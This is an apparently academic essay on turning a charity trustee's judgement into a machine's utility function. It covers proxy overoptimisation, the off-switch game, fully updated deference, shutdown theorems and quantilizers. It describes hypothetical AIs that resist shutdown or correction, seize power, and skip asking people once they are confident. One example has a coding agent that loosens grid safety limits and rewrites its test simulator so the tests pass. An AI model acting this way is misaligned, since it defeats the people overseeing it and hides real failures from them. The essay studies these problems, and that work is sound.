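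The harm was trivial, but a good judge could easily miss this kind of error. One goblin in one answer can be charming, and it would not be a mistake to rate that answer highly. The problem is that goblins appear too often, which no one sees when rating answers one at a time. The trustee's function could fail in the same way, by choosing only charities with inspiring directors. That portfolio would not deserve her approval, even though each grant in it might.

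These effects do not require a model to have any view about its grader. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that could. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI have since developed a test for models that prioritise pleasing the grader over doing the task. They use invented documents to teach a model that its grader likes one thing and another authority likes something else, then track which of the two the model favours as training proceeds. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate their finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose rewards came from automatic checks of its answers, and did not find the effect. This was one small replication on one model, and the automatic checks meant there was no human judge to please.

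### What a gold model cannot show

The measured curves show how well one network predicts another, called the gold model. The experiments assume that a single function gives the value of every option, which is what the trustee's analyst most needs to establish. A gold model scores any response it receives, so its ranking has no gaps. The ranking doesn't change after a choice is made, and with noiseless labels it contains no contradictions. Unlike a trustee, a gold model cannot consult a colleague before an irreversible decision or decline to judge something outside its experience. If the trustee's wisdom lies partly in doing these things, an experiment with a gold model leaves that part out.

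An experiment with a gold model also cannot separate values from mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments capture the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their example of the second kind is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In an experiment with a gold model, the labels are correct by definition, so the hand would count as a success. If the trustee misreads foreign budgets, a gold model trained on her choices would reproduce her error, and a proxy that copied it would get full marks.

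The gold model may also be wrong about the responses that matter most, because it is itself a reward model and strong optimisation of a proxy leads to text unlike anything people have judged. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same strange response, the measured score rises where a person would see a decline, so the real peak could come earlier than the measured one. The real peak could also come later, since the gold model might underrate an unusual response that a wise person would recognise as excellent.

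One can defend the method as a test of a necessary condition. A proxy that stops matching the judgements of a fixed, consistent network under optimisation is unlikely to keep matching those of a person, who is neither fixed nor consistent. On that view, the falling parts of the curves are much more informative about the trustee's function than the rising parts. The rising parts show that moderate optimisation can improve on the reference policy by the gold model's standard. Whether the trustee would agree depends on how well that standard matches what she would approve of after looking into a proposal properly.

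The analyst could measure this on a small scale. He could have the machine use its function to pick the best of 5, of 50 and of 500 applications from each year, then mix the winners together and give the trustee their full files without telling her which size of search each came from. She would rate each one twice, once at a glance and again after a visit. If her first ratings rose with the size of the search while her second ratings fell, he would know that searching harder had led the machine to choose applications that impressed her more but were worse for the fund.

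## Wise habits that depend on limited knowledge and on means

The trustee phones two or three people before she makes a grant she cannot take back. A utility function that scores only the grants leaves out those calls. If the analyst lets the machine make calls too, but lowers its score for the time they take, how often it calls will depend on how confident it already is about the grant.

### What a phone call is worth

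Suppose a gift of land is worth +10 if the charity is sound and −20 if it isn't. A call is worth −1 and always reveals which is true. Let $p$ be the machine's probability that the charity is sound.

| Option | Expected value | At $p = 0.6$ | At $p = 0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give without calling | $10p - 20(1-p)$ | −2 | 9.1 |
| Call, then give only if the charity is sound | $10p - 1$ | 5 | 8.7 |
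| Refuse without calling | $0$ | 0 | 0 |

Calling is the best option when $p$ is between 10 and 95 per cent. If the trustee is usually about 60 per cent sure, she calls every time. A machine that has read every set of accounts in the county may be 97 per cent sure, in which case it never calls, although it maximises the same function.

If the 97 per cent is right, the machine saves 0.4 per gift by not ringing, and the trustee should be pleased. If the true chance is 60 per cent, giving without a call loses 2 on average, where a call would have gained 5. That is worse by 7, more than seventeen times the saving. The machine would ring only if its estimate allowed for being this wrong. Even a 6 per cent chance of it would be enough, because the overall probability would then drop below 95 per cent.

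Harder search makes such mistakes more common among the options the machine rates highest. For example, a machine might assess a thousand applications, of which 100 have a 97 per cent chance of being sound and the other 900 have a 60 per cent chance. It rates the first group correctly but also gives one in ten of the second group a 97 per cent chance. Of the 190 charities it rates at 97 per cent, only about 79 per cent are sound. Giving to all of them without calling yields 3.8 per gift, and calling first yields 6.9.

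The size of the possible loss also matters. At 97 per cent confidence, a call is worth making if a bad gift would lose more than about 33. So if the utility function records how terrible some irreversible mistakes are, the machine will still call before risking one. The same reasoning applies to waiting. A trustee who waits a year for a charity's next accounts gives up time to get information, and a machine that rates its own forecast of the accounts as reliable will not wait.

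Moderation can also come from ignorance. Suppose only one of two literacy schemes works, and £$x$ million spent on that scheme is worth $\ln x$. An agent who thinks the first scheme has a probability $p$ of being the one that works does best to give it a share $p$ of the money. At 50 per cent she divides £10 million evenly, but at 97 per cent she gives £9.7 million to the first scheme and £0.3 million to the second. If instead both schemes work and she maximises $\ln x + \ln y$, where £$x$ million and £$y$ million are the amounts she gives them, she divides the money evenly however much she learns. A record of even splits fits both explanations, but under the first she would stop splitting evenly once she learned that one scheme was more likely to work.

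### Letting someone say no

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use similar reasoning to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. The robot wants to maximise her utility, but it doesn't know the utility $U$ that the action would give her. If she allows the action exactly when $U$ is not negative, then waiting beats the robot's next best option by

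$$\Delta = \min\{\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid U > 0]\,P(U > 0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U < 0]\,P(U < 0) \,\}.$$

The first term is the good the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. For the gift of land, $\Delta$ is the smaller of $10p$ and $20(1-p)$. If asking lowers utility by $c$, deferring is worthwhile when $\Delta > c$, which again holds for $p$ between 10 and 95 per cent.

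In the original game asking has no downside, so a robot with any real doubt about the sign of $U$ does best to ask, but the advantage can be tiny. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which a digital assistant may book an expensive hotel for Alice. If the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5. The more confident assistant therefore does better by not asking if Alice minds the interruption even slightly (by more than 0.5).

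The human may also answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery, and observe that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They describe the human by $\pi(U)$, the probability that she allows an action of utility $U$. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

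$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is larger when the robot is less certain and when her decisions depend more closely on what the action is worth.

Suppose the trustee's adviser is right four times in five and the call is free. If the machine must obey the answer, it does better to act alone once it is more than about 89 per cent sure. If it may ignore the answer, the call does no harm, but it may do no good either. A machine that starts at 97 per cent and hears "no" is still 89 per cent sure, and giving the land is still worth 6.7, so it would go ahead anyway. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) draws the same lesson from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' results: a robot that is too certain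 of what the human wants, and knows she is irrational, has less incentive to let her switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A designer could make the machine less sure than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

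The argument for accepting free advice rests on a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. If an agent will learn which of several events $E$ has happened before choosing an option $f$, then

$$\sum_E P(E)\, \max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f].$$

Neth points out that this assumes the agent maximises expected utility, is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly, and keeps the same options and values after it learns. An agent who gives special weight to worst cases may refuse free information because it could mislead her. Many people give worst cases special weight in the Allais gambles. If the trustee is one of them, a function that captured her attitude to risk might lead the machine to refuse advice that an expected-utility maximiser would take.

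A well-informed machine may also fail to ask because it expects the question to change nothing. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that detects a broken shelf bracket its operator cannot see. A fast grab is worth −840 to her if the bracket is broken and +430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she expects the grab to be worth +49 and would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot makes the dangerous grab without asking.

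If she and the robot both treat a question as a warning, she stops the robot when it asks. The robot should then ask whenever the chance that she would want to prevent the accident exceeds the cost of asking divided by the harm avoided, net of any cost of intervening. Here that threshold is 100/840, or about 12 per cent. The trustee's friends probably know that a call from her means something is wrong. If a machine rang them about every grant, they could no longer tell that from a call. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds more generally that private information can lead an AI to avoid shutdown even when it is helping perfectly rational people.

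### Learning her values first

A machine that is uncertain about what the trustee values, as well as about charities, has a reason to let her correct it. But it can also reduce its uncertainty by studying her, which weakens that reason. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains this difficulty.

Suppose the machine has been favouring the clinic, and the trustee moves to switch it off. It infers that she values the clinic less than it thought. That leaves two equally likely accounts of her values, $U_2$, on which literacy matters most, and $U_3$, on which wetlands do. Let $m$ be the best compromise the machine can find, and let $h_2$ and $h_3$ be what she would do with the fund herself on each account. The machine prefers being switched off to carrying on with the compromise if

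$$\tfrac12 U_2(m) + \tfrac12 U_3(m) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(h_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(h_3).$$

If the compromise scores 4 out of 10 on both accounts and she would achieve 7 on whichever is correct, the machine defers to her. It can do so even if it is much better than she is at running a fund, because only she knows what to aim for.

But the machine has a further option, which is to stay on, find out which account is right, and then maximise that. Write $\ell$ for the result. The machine defers, at a cost $c$, only if

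$$\mathbb{E}[U(h)] - c \;>\; \max\{\, \mathbb{E}[U(m)],\; \mathbb{E}[U(\ell)] \,\}.$$

If learning first would achieve 9, the machine refuses to let her switch it off, even if it has not learned anything yet. It only needs to predict that it will learn.

Making her values impossible to learn does not help. The machine defers to her because it treats her actions as evidence of what she values. If her actions do reflect her values, the machine can learn from them, and otherwise it has no reason to expect her to run the fund better than it would. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over the values she might still have, and this average is a fixed utility function like any other.

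Supporters of the approach can fairly point out that by refusing, the machine achieves 9 by her own values where she would have achieved 7. If its starting assumptions lead it to her true values once it has enough evidence, it is right to carry on. Arbital accepts this, and says that anyone who could write down such assumptions could simply let the machine run. But nobody knows how to write them down, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that her behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish her values from her mistakes.

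The machine may be uncertain about the wrong things. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) caricatures this problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It might keep asking people about colours without ever asking whether they want paperclips. Likewise, a machine that is certain wetlands are worthless will consult the trustee about the clinic and the school but dismiss her complaints about the wetlands as sentiment.

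Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* therefore calls for something closer to humility. *Corrigibility* is an AI's willingness to accept correction. The machine would have to allow that its whole method of learning her values might be wrong, without treating that possibility as "just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". No calculation of the kind above can do this, because each one takes its probabilities as given.

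### Paying the machine to be careful

If doubt cannot guarantee that the machine keeps calling people, the analyst could make the calls valuable in themselves, say by adding 2 points for each one. At 97 per cent, calling once is then worth 10.7, compared with 9.1 for not calling. But each further call also adds 2 points and subtracts 1, so the machine calls a second person, and even a hundredth, after the first has settled the question.

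He could reward only one call per gift, but then the machine gains by splitting one gift into a hundred small ones. He could reward only calls that resolve a real doubt, but then it gains by not reading the accounts, which might have resolved the doubt without a call. Both tactics help maximise the utility function he wrote, and a stronger optimiser will find more of them.

A penalty works better. Suppose the machine loses 2 points whenever it gives without calling. At 97 per cent, giving without a call is worth 7.1, so it calls, and it gains nothing by calling twice. But if it can ring a friend who always says yes, and loses 0.1 points by doing so, it gets 9.0, which is more than the 8.7 for a real consultation. To prevent this, the analyst has to specify what counts as consulting someone properly, which the record didn't show.

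Rewarding the machine for accepting a refusal has a similar flaw. If a refusal is worth more to it than a gift, it will propose bad gifts to be refused, and if a refusal is worth less, it has a reason to avoid asking. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems about this kind of difficulty. They suggest that agents who satisfy some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so.

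Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, February 2026) describes a more alarming case. An AI that valued the total amount of corrigible (correctable) behaviour in its own future would resist correction and have a reason to seize power, so that nobody could ever make it less corrigible.

### Promoting kindness kindly

Grietzer thinks it is a mistake to treat qualities such as kindness as quantities to maximise. On his account, people who value kindness try to make themselves and others kinder, but by kind means. His formula is "promote x x-ingly". Mathematicians, for example, promote mathematics by doing excellent mathematics, and friends deepen a friendship by being good friends.

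He calls these activities *practices*, meaning networks of actions, habits, standards and resources in which doing well now tends to make it possible to do well later. His main example is good mathematics, which the mathematician Terence Tao describes as building on earlier achievements and leading to further ones of many kinds. Grietzer argues that it would be artificial to divide this into a goal (the total amount of good mathematics) and a means of reaching it. The trustee's work is similar, because when she deals fairly with directors, they tell her the truth, which lets her make better and fairer grants the following year.

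Grietzer argues that a "type mismatch" arises when someone translates values of this kind into a utility function that ranks whole futures and treats actions as mere means. Part of the problem is that practices limit the ways people influence the future. Scientists mostly try to spread what they think is true by publishing research. If they cared only about maximising belief in the truth, they would also use propaganda, bribes and fraud, and science would become worse at finding out which of them was right.

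The quantity being maximised also loses its meaning outside the practice. Suppose Aristotle's work is the best philosophy there has been. A maximiser of total philosophical excellence would have to consider filling the universe with copies of ancient Greece, and decide whether duplicates count for less. Grietzer thinks such questions have only arbitrary answers, and someone trying to write good philosophy never has to ask them.

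He claims that in ordinary circumstances, for a quality like kindness, there is nearly always some very kind action that also does a lot to promote kindness. Where there is no such action, acting well and promoting the good require different actions. He doesn't claim that good means always produce the best results. For example, if a billionaire offered \$100 billion to mathematics on the condition that a leading mathematician do some long division by hand, the most useful piece of mathematics would not be the most excellent.

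For those cases he proposes a rule. Let $x(a)$ rate how kind, honest or careful an action $a$ is, and let $X$ be the total for the agent's later actions. The agent chooses the action that maximises

$$V(a) = f\big(x(a)\big) + g\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid a]\big),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are both bounded and $g$ has the tighter bound. Suppose $f$ runs from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3, and the machine suspects that a charity's director has padded her figures.

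| Action | Honesty now, $f$ | Future honesty, $g$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the whole case to her | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Put the case to her but withhold an informant's name | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Trap her with a forged letter that frightens every charity into honesty | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The machine gives up a little candour to protect the informant, who may then come forward again. It will not forge the letter, because future honesty can add at most 3 points. A machine that maximised total honesty would forge it if that led to enough honesty later. The bound also removes most of the reward for endless telephone calls, because a thousand careful acts in the future are worth at most 3 points.

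The rule still depends on a person or a network to rate the actions. Grietzer suggests that a language model could supply the ratings during training and that human experts could judge successive versions. But a machine that searches for the action with the highest rating for honesty will favour actions that the model overrates, as it would with any other proxy. It might find an answer that is technically true but misleading. The bound on $f$ limits how much one overrated action can gain, but not how often the machine will choose one.

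Grietzer acknowledges another weak point, which is that it can be unclear what counts as part of a practice. Picking up a pen is plausibly part of doing mathematics, and harvesting the Earth for computing power plausibly isn't, but he thinks the cases in between are hard. A stronger machine can take more of these in-between actions.

### One function for each day

Grietzer's rule assigns each available action a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest. On any one occasion, the rule is therefore a utility function. Grietzer grants in his notes that one can describe his practical reasoners as maximising expected utility, but with an unnatural-looking function whose concepts mix actions with outcomes.

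This is a smaller concession than it seems, because any behaviour at all fits some utility function, as the trivial function showed. Grietzer's claim is about what the function has to contain. He counts an agent as *consequentialist* if the value it assigns to a whole course of events hardly depends on whether the agent itself performs the action in question. By that definition, a function of patients treated and children taught is consequentialist, and his rule is not. An analyst who wants to preserve the trustee's honesty or care has to score how the trustee acts as well as the results.

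The rule also supplies a different function each day. Suppose the machine could prevent five lies next year by telling one tomorrow. Today, all six lies fall under $g$, which favours telling one to prevent five, but tomorrow the first lie will fall under $f$, and the machine will refuse to tell it. A planner that maximised today's function over the whole year would schedule the lie. The rule avoids this only if the rating already treats planning a lie as dishonest. So a machine that applies the rule afresh to each action can behave well where one that plans far ahead with a single day's function would not.

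### What the informed trustee would say

Many philosophers would think this gives too much weight to the trustee's habits. According to *ideal-advisor theories*, what is good for a person is what she would want for her actual self if she were fully informed and reasoned well. Peter Railton defended a version in the 1980s, and Smith's advice model is a similar account of reasons. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity in his proposal for *coherent extrapolated volition*. He proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, where those wishes would agree.

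On this view, the trustee rings people to make good gifts, and she would think it absurd to ring if she already knew the answers. Johnson and colleagues say that people who lived in a textbook would not need wisdom, and their cardiologist would have no reason to consult her junior colleague if she already knew the patient's history. Needless caution is also wasteful. If the machine's 97 per cent is well founded, a thousand unnecessary calls lose 400 points, as much good as forty sound gifts of land would do.

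Ignorance may also explain much of the concern about means. People distrust those who lie for a good cause partly because such liars are often wrong about the cause. Scientists need their filter because none of them can be sure of being right. Grietzer concedes that the filter might not deter an optimiser powerful enough to simulate whole civilisations. He thinks that for everyone else, the best way to improve a practice's future is to contribute something excellent to it.

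Ideal-advisor theories can also give weight to means as well as results. If the trustee values honesty for its own sake, she will presumably still value it when she knows more, and her informed self will tell the machine not to lie. The theories imply that a habit should survive exactly when she would still want it after learning everything relevant.

That standard separates two kinds of phone call that look alike in her record. Before giving away land, she rings an accountant and the families who live beside it. If someone told her in advance exactly what they would all say, she would stop ringing the accountant but might well go on ringing the families, because the decision affects their homes and she thinks they are entitled to a say. Johnson and colleagues note that most models of wisdom include concern for others and the common good as well as good thinking.

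| What the machine does | Fidelity test | Endorsement test |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the accountant, with good reason to be confident | Fails against her past behaviour, passes if she would act the same with its knowledge | Passes |
| Skips the accountant, with mistaken confidence | Fails | Fails |
| Skips the families after predicting their answer correctly | Fails | Fails, if she thinks they are entitled to a say |
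| Rings a hundred people about one gift | Fails | Fails |

A defender of practices and an ideal-advisor theorist could agree on every row, but they disagree about who applies the endorsement test. The fully informed trustee doesn't exist, so the machine has to predict what she would say. As it grows more confident in that prediction, it has less reason to ask the actual trustee, which is the problem of fully updated deference again. Arbital also describes extrapolated volition as an informal suggestion that doesn't seem possible to write as a simple function of what a machine observes.

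Information can also change what the trustee cares about. Johnson and colleagues include choices whose outcomes alter the chooser's preferences in their list of intractable problems. If the trustee spent a year living by the marshes, she might come to care about them far more than she does now, and if she spent it in the children's ward she might not. Either year would leave her better informed, but the two could lead her to different views about the land. An ideal-advisor theorist can answer that a fully informed trustee would know what both years are like, but it isn't obvious that one person can take in both and still have a single set of priorities.

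A defender of practices would keep the actual trustee in charge because they think answering to her is part of serving her well. The ideal-advisor theorist would keep her in charge only if her informed self wanted that, either because the machine's predictions are unreliable or because she values making the decision herself. Her authority over the fund would then shrink as the machine improves, unless she wants to decide for herself, and a utility function that scores only what happens to the money leaves out that wish.

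## Limiting optimisation and accounting for uncertainty

A machine can adjust its scores for expected error before it chooses. If half of a high score is usually error, it can treat a clinic that scores 4 as worth 2. If it makes this correction properly for every option, its choices will on average be no worse than their corrected scores, however many options it searches. This is the best reason to hope that harder optimisation is safe.

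### Estimates that allow for error

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the disappointment that the correction is meant to remove. Suppose three options are each worth exactly 0, and an analyst's estimates of them are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With ten options, the average disappointment rises to 1.54.

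Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that if estimates are unbiased, the option with the highest estimate is on average no better than estimated. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is no higher than the best option's. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

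Smith and Winkler's remedy is to choose by the expected true value given the evidence. Let $D$ be everything the machine knows, and let $\hat v(a) = \mathbb{E}[v(a) \mid D]$. The machine picks the option $a^*$ with the highest $\hat v$. Since $D$ determines which option that is,

$$\mathbb{E}[v(a^*) \mid D] = \hat v(a^*) \ge \hat v(b) = \mathbb{E}[v(b) \mid D] \quad \text{for every option } b.$$

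The equation on the left means that the true value of the machine's choice equals its estimated value on average. The inequality means that no other way of choosing from the same evidence does better on average. Adding options cannot lower the highest $\hat v$, so a wider search cannot lower the expected true value.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls this solution "rather straightforward". Ben-Haim asks of the probability distributions it needs, "where do you get these pdf's?" The proof works for any probabilities the machine starts with, even absurd ones, but if they are wrong, it shows only that the machine does not *expect* to be disappointed. Suppose true value has a variance of 1, and the machine thinks the errors in all its scores do too, but the error variance for unfamiliar projects is really 3. The machine expects an unfamiliar project that scores 4 to be worth 2,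 but such projects are worth 1 on average.

The estimates therefore have to be right for the options that the search selects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about reward models, which can predict people's existing judgments well and still be unreliable on the outputs that optimisation selects. The machine must also account for how an option reached it, because a charity that padded its report to win money will score higher than it should. Finally, the machine cannot separate the trustee's values from her mistakes using her choices alone, so seeing more of her choices will not correct a wrong assumption about which is which.

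### What a fixed objective has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that specifying a safe objective in advance for a sufficiently capable machine takes an impractical amount of information. In their model, an *outcome* is a whole course of events with a true value between −1 and 1. A designer sends the machine a message about these values, and the machine builds its proxy objective from the message alone. It then learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

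Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two kinds of ignorance. A machine that has no information about its environment or the designer's values is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The best expected value it can achieve is $V_0$. A machine that has perfect information about its environment but pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's values can rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. The true value of what it brings about has mean $\bar V$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma$, both of which they expect to be close to zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$.

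To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true values:

$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

$\mathrm{Bern}(x)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. The number $p$ is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, which is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable machine could bring it about. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ of 0.01, the divergence in bits is

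$$0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \log_2 \frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.33.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.33 million bits.

A simple case shows where the million comes from. Suppose one outcome in a hundred is good, and the outcomes fall at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which, so the proxy must be likely to rank a good outcome first in each group. Raising that likelihood from 1 to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group, and the designer has to supply them for all million groups in advance.

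A choice from five options carries at most $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32, bits. The trustee's sixty choices therefore carry at most 139 bits, and at five choices a year she would need 200,000 years to supply the rest. But 2.33 million bits, about 290 kilobytes, is not much for a large AI company. Language models learn from far more text than that, and some of it is about what people value.

Marklund and colleagues think a designer would have to specify far more. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that shut the grid down and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many such failures to list. Specifying a single outcome, including every log and request the agent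 will ever see, might take terabytes, and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known kinds. Outcomes of the same kind have the same value, while the values of different kinds are independent. The bound then has the same form, with $p$ as the attainability of a kind of outcome. If the most attainable kind has a one in a thousand chance, the proxy needs about 2,330 bits. If the chance is one in two, fewer than 5 bits satisfy the bound.

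Marklund and colleagues argue that generalising in this way is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems right for narrow kinds, whose outcomes might differ only in one line of a log. It is less convincing for a broad kind such as "the clinic stays open and most children learn to read", which a machine could bring about in many ways. But outcomes of a broad kind differ in value, since the clinic might stay open without any nurses. The theorem is therefore most worrying if small details often change an outcome's value, as McDowell's view of ethics suggests they can.

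### Why a calibrated proxy can still fail

The bound also applies when the proxy is the expected true value given the designer's message. Marklund and colleagues prove this case first, then extend the bound to all other proxies by showing that replacing a proxy with the expected true value given that proxy never makes the result worse.

This doesn't contradict the proof that the machine gets what it expects, because what it expects may be worse than doing nothing. Suppose one in a hundred of the futures the machine could bring about is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The message identifies one future that has a 20 per cent chance of being good. The machine brings that future about and gets 0.2 on average, as it expected. But leaving the fund alone would have given 0.6, because people have spent decades making the county a decent place to live.

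The machine missed this because its scores depend only on the message. It learns what would happen if it did nothing, but doesn't use the county's present state as evidence of what people value. Its scoring function therefore gives the future in which the clinic carries on as usual a 1 per cent chance of being good, like any other future that the message doesn't mention.

The theorem would not apply to a machine that maximised expected true value given both the message and the environment. The machine could choose to do nothing, and it would know that doing nothing tends to turn out well, so on average it could not do worse than $V_0$. But it would need correct assumptions about how the world reflects people's values. The county also has damp classrooms and long waiting lists because nobody could afford to fix them. A machine that took everything in the county as a sign of what people want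 would preserve those too.

The theorem is also limited to functions of outcomes, so it does not apply to a machine that imitates the trustee's actions, or to one that follows Grietzer's rule and scores how it acts. It assumes a machine that explicitly maximises its objective and knows its environment perfectly. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns, and they leave open whether such systems behave as if they were maximising anything.

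### Some optimisation is better than none

Their third theorem, *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. The machine starts from a reference policy that picks at random among the best policies available to someone who knows nothing. It then maximises the proxy with a penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy. If some of these starting policies are sometimes truly better than others, then however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some amount of optimisation achieve more than $V_0$.

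To prove this, Marklund and colleagues use a proxy equal to a small multiple $k$ of the true value plus independent noise. As the inverse temperature rises from zero, the expected true value initially rises at a rate of $k$ times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive, so a small enough increase in the inverse temperature improves the expected true value.

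The theorem implies that the trustee's analyst could do better than picking blindly by using even a crude summary of her sixty choices. But it doesn't establish how large the improvement is or where it ends. It guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the function he has fitted may not be one. He therefore has to limit the optimisation without knowing where the harm begins, and the available methods do this in different ways.

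### Choosing at random from the top tenth

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a machine that is told to make money on the stock market and does so without regard to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer takes the options that the reference policy might choose, ranks them by proxy score, keeps the top share $q$ by probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. With $q = 1$ it follows the reference policy. As $q$ approaches zero, it ends up picking the highest-scoring option that the reference policy might choose.

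A quantilizer picks no option more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference policy $Q$ does. So if $c(a) \ge 0$ is any harm that the proxy leaves out,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_a P(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a Q(a)\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_Q[c].$$

A quantilizer limits the risk of harm even if nobody knows what the harm is. If one in ten thousand of the trustee's usual decisions would ruin a charity, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has at most a one in a thousand chance of ruining one with each decision. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the choice is very likely safe even though nobody has checked the apples.

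*when to use quantilization*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Taylor's other results. No method that departs as far from the reference policy as the quantilizer does can guarantee a smaller hidden loss, because an adversary could put all the harm on the option whose probability the method raises by the largest factor. Among methods that never multiply an option's probability by more than $1/q$, the quantilizer gets the highest average proxy score.

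To see how the choice of $q$ matters, suppose scores under the reference policy are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are accurate except for a hidden harm, which averages 0.1 under the reference policy.

| Share $q$ | Average score | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
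| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 10 | −7.33 |

The guarantee is best at a share of about 0.2. Below that, the possible harm grows faster than the score. If the hidden harm is larger, or the options' scores differ less, the best share moves towards 1, which is plain imitation.

A quantilizer also does well with the three plans from Gans. At $q = 0.5$, it picks the flashy plan 4 per cent of the time and the solid one 96 per cent, for an average true value of 0.88, compared with at most 0.862 for the tilted policy. But at $q = 0.02$, the flashy plan makes up the entire top 2 per cent, so the quantilizer always picks it and the true value falls to 0.4.

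The guarantee covers harms the proxy leaves out, but not the loss of benefits it leaves out. Suppose the trustee makes grants for roof repairs, which score badly but keep the buildings standing. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth may drop all of them. *When to use quantilization* shows that if unseen benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. The reference policy may then be acceptable overall only because its unseen benefits offset its unseen harms, and a quantilizer can keep the harms while losing the benefits.

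The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If the machine makes ten decisions in a row with $q = 0.1$, a sequence of choices can become $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Picking from the top tenth of complete ten-year plans would restore the factor of ten, but it would improve each decision much less.

*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. An imitation of the trustee learned from sixty decisions could easily assign a 1 per cent probability to an action she would never take. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ might then take that action one time in ten.

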